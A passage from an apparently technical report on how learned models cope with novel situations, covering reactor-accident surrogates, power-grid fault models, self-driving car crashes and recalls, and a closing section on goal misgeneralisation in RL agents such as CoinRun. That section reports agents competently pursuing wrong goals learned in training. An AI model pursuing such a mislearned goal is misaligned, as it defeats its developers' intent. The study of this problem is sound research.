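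Later work has focused on when to trust the system. *Trustworthiness Modeling and Evaluation for a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Wang, Lin and Dinh, 2024) addresses this question directly, and *Using Generative AI to Implement the Discrepancy Checker* (2024) proposes a new version of the checker.

### How small errors accumulate over 72 hours

NAMAC had to predict one number about the next few minutes. Jeong and colleagues tried to forecast the first 72 hours of a severe accident, one that badly damages the reactor core. They used 11,000 MAAP simulations of one type of accident in one reactor design, the Korean OPR1000. In each, the plant loses the water system that cools its pumps and other safety equipment. The simulations differ in which safety systems keep working and when operators intervene. The researchers held out 1,100 of them for testing.

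The surrogate is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models. It receives ten instrument readings, such as pressures and water levels, and ten on/off signals that record which equipment is running and what operators have done. It predicts the next set of readings from the last ten sets of values, taken 15 minutes apart. The average error for this single step is only 0.3% of each reading's full range.

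To forecast a whole accident, the surrogate starts with a little over two hours of readings from MAAP. It then makes 279 predictions in a row, using each one as an input for those that follow. The average error over the whole forecast is about 2.6%, almost nine times the single-step error. The typical forecast is still good, but across four surrogates trained from different random seeds, an average of 3.8% of forecasts fail. A forecast fails if its total squared error is larger than that of a flat line at each reading's average for that accident. This standard is lenient, because a forecast can pass it and still be badly wrong.

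A simple model shows why the length of the forecast matters. Suppose each step adds a new error ε and multiplies the existing error by a. If all the errors push in the same direction, the error after n steps is

ε · (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

With ε equal to 0.1% of the range and n = 279, the result depends heavily on a:

| Value of a | What happens to an existing error | Error after 279 steps |
|---|---|---|
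| 0.98 | It shrinks by 2% at each step | 5% of the range |
| 1 | It stays the same | 28% |
| 1.01 | It grows by 1% at each step | 150% |

In a real accident, some forecast errors can shrink over time while others grow. A relief valve that opens at a fixed pressure tends to remove earlier errors in pressure. A small error in water level can grow if it makes the model wrong about whether the top of the core is still under water. The surrogate's typical error rose from 0.16% of the range at the first forecast step to 8.3% at the last.

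The surrogate also creates its own distribution shift. In ordinary training, every input is a correct reading from MAAP. After ten steps of a forecast, all the readings it receives are its own slightly wrong predictions. Jeong and colleagues reduced this mismatch by replacing the latest correct reading with the surrogate's own prediction in some of the training examples. In their main comparison, the share of failed forecasts fell from 9.7% to 3.2%, although they also changed some other training settings. The single-step error hardly changed, so that measure alone would not have shown the improvement.

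A model with a better single-step score can still be worse at long forecasts. Before this change in training, the surrogate was most accurate per step when it predicted five minutes ahead, because readings change less in five minutes than in fifteen. But a 72-hour forecast made in five-minute steps required about three times as many steps, and 29.4% of these forecasts failed.

The forecasts also depended on information that operators would not have. The on/off signals, taken from MAAP's record of the whole accident, gave the actual times at which equipment stopped and operators acted. When the researchers froze these signals at their starting values, the typical forecast became far worse than a flat line. They recommend the surrogate for sorting through scenarios in advance and say it is not a tool for real-time decisions.

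### Screening forecasts by their distance from the training data

Even for planning, engineers need to know which forecasts to trust. Jeong and colleagues tested a screen that measures how unusual the predicted readings are compared with the training data. It uses the Mahalanobis distance:

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z is the set of ten predicted readings at one moment, and μ is their average in the training data. The matrix Σ describes how much each reading varies and how closely the readings vary together. For a single reading, D is the number of standard deviations between it and its average.

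With several readings, the formula also detects unusual combinations of them. Suppose pressure and temperature usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above average, D is about 1.0. If pressure is one standard deviation above average and temperature is one below, D is about 4.5, although neither reading is unusual by itself.

The screen averages D over the forecast and accepts the forecast if the average is below a threshold. Engineers then run MAAP for the rejected scenarios. The calculation needs only the forecast and the training data, so engineers can do it before they know the correct answer. The researchers used half of the 1,100 held-out scenarios to set the threshold so that 40% of them would pass, and the other half to test it.

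On average, the screen accepted 36.8% of the test scenarios, and none of the accepted forecasts failed with any of the four surrogates. For the surrogate the researchers examined most closely, the screen accepted 202 forecasts and rejected 348, including all 18 failures. Since none of the 202 accepted forecasts failed, the 3/p rule puts their failure rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. This figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the 40% level after comparing several options on the same scenarios.

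The results were less reassuring for the temperature of the gas or water leaving the core, an important sign of overheating. The researchers counted a forecast as wrong if it met any of these conditions:

- Its peak temperature was off by more than 100 °C.
- It reached 1,204 °C more than an hour too early or too late.
- It reached 1,204 °C when MAAP did not, or the reverse.

By this standard, an average of 8.8% of the accepted forecasts were wrong. Before screening, 21.3% of the forecasts from the surrogate examined most closely were wrong.

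The distance predicted these temperature errors poorly. Its AUC, the ranking measure used for the X-ray models, was 0.579, compared with 0.895 for outright failures and 0.5 for guessing. One reason is that an average over 72 hours can hide a short peak. Another is that a wrong forecast can consist entirely of ordinary readings. If a forecast shows the core overheating three hours late, each of its readings may look as normal as those in the correct forecast.

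Conversely, the screen rejected the forecast with the largest total error, which was far from the training data, even though its peak temperature was off by only 39 °C. A screen therefore has to suit the decision that depends on the forecast. A measure of how unusual all ten readings are is little help to an engineer who needs to know when the core will overheat.

An earlier version of the surrogate usually underestimated readings that rise as the accident gets worse. Like NAMAC's false "safe" predictions, these errors make an accident look milder than it is.

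### Different faults from the same starting state

In both reactor studies, the readings reflect the accident in progress. Grid operators also want to know in advance whether the grid could survive a fault, so that they can adjust it, but a model for this purpose receives only the state of the grid before the fault. Arowolo and colleagues used the voltage, its phase angle and two measures of power at each of the 68 buses, which gave 272 numbers in total.

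The correct answer depends on this state, X, and on the details of the fault, Φ, such as its location and which line the protection system disconnects to clear it. The standard method is to train a separate model for each fault, so Φ is fixed and does not have to be an input. If operators use that model for a different fault, its inputs are the same but the correct answers may differ. This is concept shift, the type of distribution shift that cannot be detected from the inputs.

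In the simulations, the grid stayed stable from 99% of starting states after one of the 22 faults, but from only 9% after another. A perfect model of the first fault would predict "stable" for 99% of starting states, so it would be wrong about at least 90% of them if the second fault occurred. More data on the first fault would not help, and a check for unusual inputs would not detect the problem because the inputs would look normal.

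The solution is to make the fault part of the input. A simple identification number is not enough, because the number of a new fault has no known relationship to the others. Arowolo and colleagues instead described each fault's location by its electrical distance from eight reference buses. For buses i and j, this distance is

d = |zᵢᵢ + zⱼⱼ − zᵢⱼ − zⱼᵢ|

where the z values are impedances, which describe how a current at one bus affects the voltage there or at another. Two buses with a strong electrical connection are close together on this scale, even if they are far apart on a map. A new fault then has a position among the known ones, and the model can draw on its neighbours. A second version also described how these distances change once the protection system disconnects a line.

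The researchers used TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on 100 million artificial datasets. For a new task, users give it labelled examples along with the new cases, much as they would put examples in a language model's prompt, and it needs no further training.

| Examples supplied | Balanced accuracy | Unstable cases detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 examples of each of the 22 faults | 93.5% | 90.1% |
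| Examples of the other faults, plus 10 of the new one | 87.3% | 83.6% |
| Examples of faults at other buses only, plus 10 of the new one | 80.0% | 78.2% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on stable cases and the accuracy on unstable cases. The first row used more examples in total, so it is not exactly comparable with the others. Those rows still show that new faults were easier to classify at familiar buses than at new ones. Without the ten extra examples, describing the location helped a lot at familiar buses but very little at new ones.

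Ten examples help partly because they show roughly how often the new fault makes the grid unstable. Simulating ten examples on this small grid takes about two seconds. Running a few simulations is often a practical solution, but only for faults that engineers have anticipated.

Even familiar faults can be difficult to predict if they are rarely dangerous. The hardest such fault left the grid stable from 99% of starting states, so a model that always predicted "stable" would have been 99% accurate without detecting any unstable cases. With one model for all 22 faults, TabPFN detected 58.9% of the unstable cases for this fault, and an earlier method detected 3.1%.

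### Measurements that carry over to new grid conditions

A model is more likely to work in new conditions if its inputs include the effects of the fault. In *Understanding the Limits of Snapshot-Based Fault Diagnosis in Distribution Networks*, Phung, Le and Nguyen (2026) studied the local networks that deliver electricity to customers. Their models use voltages from just before and during a fault to identify its type. Solar panels and batteries make this harder because their electronics limit the current they feed into a fault.

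The researchers compared several ways of describing the voltages. The simplest used four summary figures calculated across all the lines, such as the average voltage and the largest change. The most detailed gave the size and timing of the voltage on every line. A third used sequence components, which are quantities engineers had long calculated to analyse faults.

In a normal three-phase supply, three equal voltages rise and fall a third of a cycle apart. Any three voltages can be split into three sequence components, one with this pattern (positive sequence), one with the pattern in reverse order (negative sequence) and one in which all three voltages rise and fall together (zero sequence). If one voltage falls to 40% of normal and the others do not change, the positive component is 80% of normal and the other two are 20% each. If all three voltages fall to 40%, the positive component is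 40% and the others are zero.

In a balanced network, each type of fault therefore leaves a different pattern:

| Fault | Negative sequence | Zero sequence |
|---|---|---|
| One line to the ground | Present | Present |
| Between two lines | Present | Absent |
| All three lines | Absent | Absent |

The pattern comes from the symmetry of the fault, so adding solar panels should change the pattern less than the size of the voltage drop. To test this, Phung and colleagues used a public dataset of 12,600 simulated faults on a 240-bus network in Iowa, with six levels of local generation. They trained a model on the faults with no local generation and tested it on the other five levels.

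| Description of the voltages | Trained and tested on all six levels | Trained without local generation, tested with it |
|---|---|---|
| Four summary figures | 87.3% | 81–84% |
| Sequence components and related figures | 91.3% | 89–90% |
| Full detail for every line | 88.4% | 86–87% |

The sequence components gave the best accuracy in the new conditions and lost only one or two percentage points. But the full description lost about as little, so this experiment is stronger evidence against the summary figures than for sequence components in particular. Averaging all the lines together discards most of the pattern that identifies the fault.

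The models also performed fairly well when demand changed. On three smaller test networks, training at low demand and testing at high demand reduced accuracy by 1.2 to 2.8 points. Losing one of the three voltage sensors reduced accuracy more, by 3 to 8 points.

Faults with high electrical resistance remained hard to identify because they barely change the voltages, sometimes by less than the sensors' error. On the smallest network, with three sensors of a common accuracy class, the model identified 98–100% of faults with a resistance below 1 ohm but only 66% of those between 32 and 100 ohms, which rose to 99.7% with perfect sensors. Phung and colleagues compared thirteen kinds of model and found that the best ones performed almost equally well, so better sensors would help more than a better model.

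### New samples, new severities and new types

All four studies tested models on cases absent from the training data, but those cases were new to different degrees. A case may be a new sample from within the range that the training data cover. It may be a new severity, with the same cause as accidents in the training data but outside their range. Or it may be a new type of accident with a different cause, such as a ruptured steam generator tube for a model trained on pump failures.

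| Test | What was new | Degree of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| NAMAC, pump slowing at the training rate | How long the pump slowed and its final speed | Sample |
| 72-hour accident forecasts | The combination and timing of equipment failures and operator actions | Sample |
| NAMAC, pump slowing faster or more slowly | The rate of slowing | Severity |
| Grid security | The location of the short circuit or the line disconnected | Same type of fault in a new place |
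| Fault diagnosis | The amount of local generation | Same types of fault in new surroundings |

None of these tests involved a new type of accident. Every fault in the grid-security study was a short circuit across all three lines that lasted a tenth of a second. Jeong and colleagues say their surrogate's performance is unknown for other accidents, including pipe breaks, ruptured tubes and a complete loss of power.

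Developers can often turn a new severity into a new sample by widening the training range. Lin and colleagues' simulator could slow the pump at any rate, so they could have trained NAMAC on faster failures too. A real accident might still exceed the wider range, but because the rate of slowing is a single number, a system that measures that rate can check whether it is outside the range.

No similar number measures the difference between a pump failure and a ruptured tube. A physical simulator such as MAAP has an advantage here over the surrogate that imitates it. It can calculate an accident nobody has simulated before, as long as its equations cover the processes involved, because the laws of physics are the same in every accident. An ordinary surrogate learns only from the results of past simulations, although physics-informed learning is meant to narrow this gap by building physical equations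 into training.

Jeong and colleagues propose returning doubtful cases to MAAP, which would keep the simulator's advantage if the screen flagged new types of accident as doubtful. The screen might miss them because it measures how unusual the surrogate's forecast is, and a surrogate trained on one type of accident may produce a familiar-looking forecast for another.

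## Self-driving cars and unusual road situations

Self-driving cars have had real accidents, while the reactor and grid models have been tested only on simulated ones. Investigators and companies have published enough detail about some of these real accidents to show where the software went wrong.

Most self-driving cars process a scene in three stages. Perception finds the objects around the car and gives each a class, such as "cyclist". Prediction estimates where each object will go in the next few seconds, and planning chooses a path and speed. Perception and prediction usually rely on learned models, while planning often includes hand-written rules.

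### Three collisions

#### A pedestrian with a bicycle

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. In a 2019 report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software did in the seconds before the crash.

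| Seconds before impact | Class assigned | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
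| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car was travelling at 44 mph and was about 110 metres away when its radar first detected the pedestrian. Hard braking, at 7 m/s², would have stopped it in about 28 metres. But each time the software reclassified her, it did not use her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never recognised her steady movement across the road. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would keep to their lanes. Uber's engineers had not designed it to handle pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing.

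Once the software recognised the danger, a rule delayed braking for one second. Uber had added the rule because it was concerned about false alarms. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, whereas immediate hard braking would have reduced the speed to roughly 17 mph. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking and was relying on a safety operator, who was looking at a phone. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

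The road was ordinary and the weather was clear, but a person was walking with a bicycle in a place where the software did not account for pedestrians. A learned classifier probably caused the shifting classifications, but discarding the tracking history and delaying the braking were design decisions. A better design would have braked for anything moving into the car's path, whatever its class. The crash therefore supports Adelard's emphasis on specifications and the whole system more than it supports blaming the model alone.

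#### An articulated bus

In March 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph, injuring nobody. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, explained the error in a blog post. The car had correctly detected the bus, including the joint that lets its front and rear sections point in different directions. The bus then pulled out from a stop ahead of the car, and its rear section hid the front one. The software kept predicting the movement of the hidden front section and predicted that the rear would follow it. When the bus stopped, the car reacted to this prediction instead of the visible rear section, and braked too late.

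A Cruise self-driving car hit the back of a bus that was leaving a stop. Buses leave stops all the time, but this one was articulated, and the car could no longer see its front half. The fault was in how the software tracked and predicted the movement of articulated vehicles, though Cruise did not say whether that part was learned or hand-written. Cruise recalled the software in 300 cars. The special treatment of articulated vehicles was meant to improve predictions, but a simpler system that treated the back of the bus as a solid obstacle might have braked in time.

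#### A pickup truck on tow

In December 2023 in Phoenix, a car from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup was at an angle, partly in a traffic lane and partly in the central turning lane. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo had passengers, and the damage was minor.

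Waymo attributed the fault to prediction in the account it published with a recall of 444 vehicles in February 2024. The cars detected the pickup but mispredicted its movement because its orientation did not match that of the tow truck. The way a truck points is normally a good clue to where it will go, but here the tow truck controlled the pickup's movement, so this is a structural difference. Waymo did not say whether the prediction came from a learned model.

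In the second collision, a Waymo with the same software as the first made the same mistake. Two human drivers might also both misjudge an odd-looking tow, but their errors would be independent.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while students were getting off. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and the regulator thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

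Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December. Its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) again points to a failure after perception. The cars detected the buses and stopped or began to stop. But they sometimes then predicted that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

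The instruction to keep out of the way of priority vehicles is sensible when a city bus is about to leave a stop, and it had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. The problem began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The new prediction method and the old instruction were each reasonable alone, but together they produced a dangerous action.

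Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, agree with Adelard that retraining a model makes earlier tests obsolete. Changes elsewhere in the system can do the same. In the Waymo case, a change in one component made an unchanged component unsafe.

Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October. Between 5 and 17 November they installed an update that made the cars prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service.

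#### An incident after the update

Waymo's driverless cars continued to pass school buses illegally. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 violations by 20 January 2026, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). Waymo had tested its software on the district's own buses in December.

The NTSB described one of the later incidents in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo in Austin met a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

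The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. But its account differs from the recall report in that this car acted on a wrong answer from a person and drove on. The software had been unsure and had asked for help, as a cautious system should, but this safeguard failed because the person was mistaken.

#### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents the agency had counted came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete.

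NHTSA has not established why the later incidents happened, and a recall query is not a finding that the fix failed. The total is also unknown because NHTSA marked it as confidential in its filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that the company also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and that it supported further discussion of recall procedures for software that changes over time.

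Neither side's figure shows whether the update helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and the period since then is much longer, so most incidents could have happened after the update even if they had become less frequent. Citations also undercount violations, because a camera or police officer has to record each one. The first known incident in Waymo's recall report did not lead to a citation.

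### Why a fix can miss variants

A self-driving car might pass a stopped school bus for several reasons. It might fail to see the lights, misread a flashing signal in low sun, conclude that it is in the way, or receive bad advice. An update that removes one of these causes leaves the others in place. Engineers usually find causes by studying recorded incidents, so they are most likely to fix the ones that have already led to incidents.

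Replaying those recordings with the updated software has the same limit. If the software stops correctly in all of them, engineers know that it handles those buses, from those angles, in that traffic. They still have to judge whether it will handle others. A hand-written rule such as "stay stopped while the arm is out" covers every case in which the car recognises the arm, but only those. A model trained on the recordings may generalise further, or it may learn a shortcut that fails in other situations.

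A fix can also go too far. If a car stayed still for every bus with flashing lights, it might block one trying to leave a stop. The engineers need a correction that distinguishes buses the car should wait for from buses it should make way for, and a few incidents may not be enough to work out the difference.

Waymo's experience with roadworks also shows how hard it is to prevent failures across a group of related situations. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026). It restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy, according to NHTSA. On 17 November California ordered its cars off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", after what the company called construction zone encounters on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026). State officials said that three cars had entered restricted construction zones on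 separate occasions and that another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

Two more recalls followed that month, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and the other for cars that did not stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, while a report cited by The Machine Record gives 3,871. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries. A human driver would understand a closed ramp and a closed lane to mean much the same thing, but these accounts do not establish that the June and November cases had the same technical cause.

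When engineers cannot yet correct the behaviour, they can narrow the operational domain. Another 2026 recall covered 3,791 Waymo vehicles that might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. According to *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026), the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure. This protects against floods that can be predicted from forecasts or maps, but would not protect against one caused by a burst water main on a dry day.

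### The long tail

A truck towed backwards is so rare that a developer could reasonably leave it out of a test plan, but there are so many such situations that together they are common. Engineers call them the long tail of driving. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2018 that the shape of this tail determines whether developers can ever make a car safe enough by finding and fixing surprises one at a time.

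An invented example shows why. Suppose one city has 10,000 kinds of unusual situation, each of which a car meets once in 10 million miles on average. Another city has a million kinds, each met once in a billion miles. In both cities, a car meets something unusual about every 1,000 miles. If a kind of situation occurs once in L miles, the chance that a fleet has never met it after M miles is e^(−M/L). Adding up the kinds that remain gives the average distance to the next new one:

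| Miles the fleet has driven | City with 10,000 kinds | City with a million kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2,700 miles | 1,010 miles |
| 100 million | 22 million miles | 1,100 miles |
| 1 billion | Almost nothing new left | 2,700 miles |

In the first city, developers could fix each problem as it appeared and would be nearly finished after 100 million miles. The same effort would hardly reduce the number of surprises in the second city, so a model that generalises well is much more valuable there.

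Developers can estimate which city theirs resembles. A formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once:

share of future events that will be of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (all events seen)

If a fleet has logged 1,000 unusual events and 400 of them are the only example of their kind, about 40% of the next unusual events will be of a new kind. This estimate assumes that roads do not change, and it depends on how people categorise events. An engineer who files a pickup towed backwards at an angle under "towed vehicles" will count fewer new kinds than one who gives it a category of its own. The narrower category is the right one if the software handles ordinary tows well and this one badly, but the engineer may learn that only from a collision.

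Most unusual situations are harmless, such as a man in a chicken costume at a bus stop, so frequency alone does not determine risk. A rare situation matters if it is dangerous in itself or if the software responds to it badly, and developers often do not know which situations the software will handle badly.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

These incidents come from fleets that drive a great deal, and a list of failures does not show how often they happen. Waymo has published the most detailed comparisons with human drivers. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with police crash records from the same areas. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles with those for privately insured human drivers. Waymo has since extended its own crash comparison to 127 million miles, up to September 2025,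 and BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* also quotes the results.

| Comparison | Outcome | Waymo's rate relative to human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re and Waymo, 25.3 million miles | Property damage claims | 88% lower |
| | Bodily injury claims | 92% lower |
| Kusano and colleagues, 56.7 million miles | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 85% lower |
| | Crashes that injured a pedestrian | 92% lower |
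| Waymo, 127 million miles | Crashes with any injury | 80% lower |
| | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 91% lower |
| | Crashes that injured a pedestrian | 92% lower |

These large differences held as the mileage grew. The crash comparisons count every collision that meets the injury threshold, including those in which another driver was at fault. They also adjust the human figures for where Waymo drives, because a mile in central San Francisco is more dangerous than a mile in a quiet suburb.

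The main objections concern the comparison group and the small number of severe crashes. Waymo's staff produced or helped produce all three analyses, although much of the crash data comes from federally required reports. The human figure for injury crashes includes a correction for unreported crashes, which NHTSA has estimated at 32% of injury crashes. Removing this correction would reduce Waymo's 80% advantage only to about 71%. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic emergency braking, so a sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat.

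For serious injuries, the 95% confidence interval around Kusano and colleagues' figure ran from 39% to 99%. Deaths are rarer still. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only one or two deaths in 127 million miles, too few for a useful comparison.

The mileage figures also combine many software releases and a changing operational domain. A new release can quickly make an old average out of date, as the school-bus fault shows. The human comparison covers ordinary streets, and Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, after the period in the table, so the results provide little evidence about closed freeway lanes.

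The crash statistics also leave out close calls. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, so the fault did not affect the crash rate. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company's claim of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, which is the same 92% reduction expressed another way. That claim can be accurate even if the cars repeatedly took risks near children that happened not to end in injury.

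Comparing a self-driving car with a human driver can be difficult even for a single crash. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Education Week (2026) reports that the injuries were minor. NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo said that the child came out from behind a parked vehicle and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6. It calculated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Even if Waymo's calculation is right about reaction times, a careful driver who saw children arriving for school might already have been going more slowly.

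#### Safer on average, but with different failures

A driverless fleet can avoid many of the crashes that people cause by drinking or looking at a phone, but it can also have more trouble with situations that people find easy. In a hypothetical example, human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 95 in ordinary traffic and 5 in unusual situations. A driverless fleet that cuts the ordinary crashes by 90% and triples the unusual ones would have 9.5 and 15 over the same distance. Its total would be about 75% lower, but most of its crashes would happen in unusual situations. More generally, as ordinary errors disappear, unusual situations make up more of the remaining risk.

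Whether such a fleet is acceptable depends partly on values. A regulator concerned only with the number of injuries would approve it. Koopman and other critics answer that a good average does not excuse dangerous driving in particular situations, especially if it moves risk onto people such as pedestrians. Both positions are reasonable, but only the critics' approach would have identified the school-bus problem before it injured someone.

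An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how differently self-driving cars and human drivers can fail. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving Cruise car, which braked hard but struck her too. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over out of traffic, its standard response, and dragged her about 20 feet. A human driver who had just hit someone would usually stop and look. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but here it injured her further.

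## Whether language models and agents keep safe behaviour in new situations

The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco could still drive, but it used that ability to do the wrong thing. Agents that learn by trial and error can fail in a similar way. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Such an agent can do more damage than one that loses its skill, which may get stuck or blunder about, because it can get past obstacles on the way to the wrong result.

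### The CoinRun experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem, using small neural networks that played simple video games. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. Even a game this simple needs long training. For example, *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, used 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps.

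In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so going right always earned the same reward as going for the coin. The researchers then moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The CoinRun agent scored badly because of underspecification, as with the pressure and humidity readings that always changed together. Two goals, reaching the coin and going right, fitted the training levels, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn. The reward was well chosen, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin, unlike a reward that lets a cleaning robot score well by covering up a mess.

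An agent that runs right will sometimes touch the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this would happen by calculating the result for an agent that could not see the coin. The real agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this hypothetical agent would, so it may have learned a weak attraction to coins. *CoinRun* offers a more ordinary explanation for a small advantage in its own tests, which is that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

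#### How much variety was enough

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, even though an agent that always ran right and missed every randomly placed coin would still have averaged 9.8 points out of 10. More randomisation reduced the problem further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost 20% of each level went on to find coins anywhere.

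An agent in a maze game needed more varied training than one in CoinRun. It had to find a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training, and it learned to go to the corner. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent still used the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Nobody could have predicted the necessary size from the CoinRun results.

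Both remedies depended on knowing which two goals to separate. *CoinRun* reports a method that requires less from developers. Its agent kept learning in levels where the coin was in a different place, without any information about reward in those levels, and learned to go for the coin. But the method still needed access to the new levels in advance. Other researchers have tried agents that ask for help when a level looks unfamiliar.

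#### Which goal the agent had learned

"Go right" and "go to the wall" also matched in every training level. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues examined the two networks involved in the training, the actor and the critic. The actor chooses the moves and learns from the critic's estimates of how much reward is still to come.

The critic's estimates for 950 images were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The estimates peaked when the agent was touching the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 trials that reached it. It would have stopped at the wall if the actor had learned the same goal as the critic. One training run had produced two different wrong goals, so inspecting the critic would have misled a developer about what the agent would do.

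Other games produced other kinds of mistake:

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with a marker | The reward is a yellow line | The maze contains a red line and a yellow gem | It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Keys and chests | The reward is for opening chests, and there are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | It collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

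The marker game has no correct answer unless someone specifies whether colour or shape matters, and nothing in the training did so. The key-collecting example is more useful for understanding real tasks. Collecting keys helped the agent get the reward, but it kept collecting them when it had far more than it could use. An intermediate step usually happens more often than the final success, which makes it easier to learn.

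#### Telling a wrong goal from lost skill

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test, which compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent took. One explanation is that the agent was heading for some goal R. The other is that it was following a fixed rule d, with no goal. Each probability is an average over the possible goals or rules, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, η:

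p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)  and  p_rule(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low and p_agent is larger than p_rule on average. The researchers calculated both for agents on a small grid. One agent walked to the place where the goal used to be. The negative logarithm of its path's probability was 14.1 if it had a goal (p_agent) and 30 if it did not (p_rule), so the path was about 8 million (e^15.9) times more probable if it had a goal. Another agent got stuck when its starting point moved. The corresponding values were 72 and 69, which gave only a 7% probability that it was pursuing a goal.

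The calculation is impractical for anything much larger than a grid, so researchers have to infer a language model's goal from its behaviour. They usually do this by finding a situation in which two candidate goals lead to different actions.

### How language models learn to behave safely

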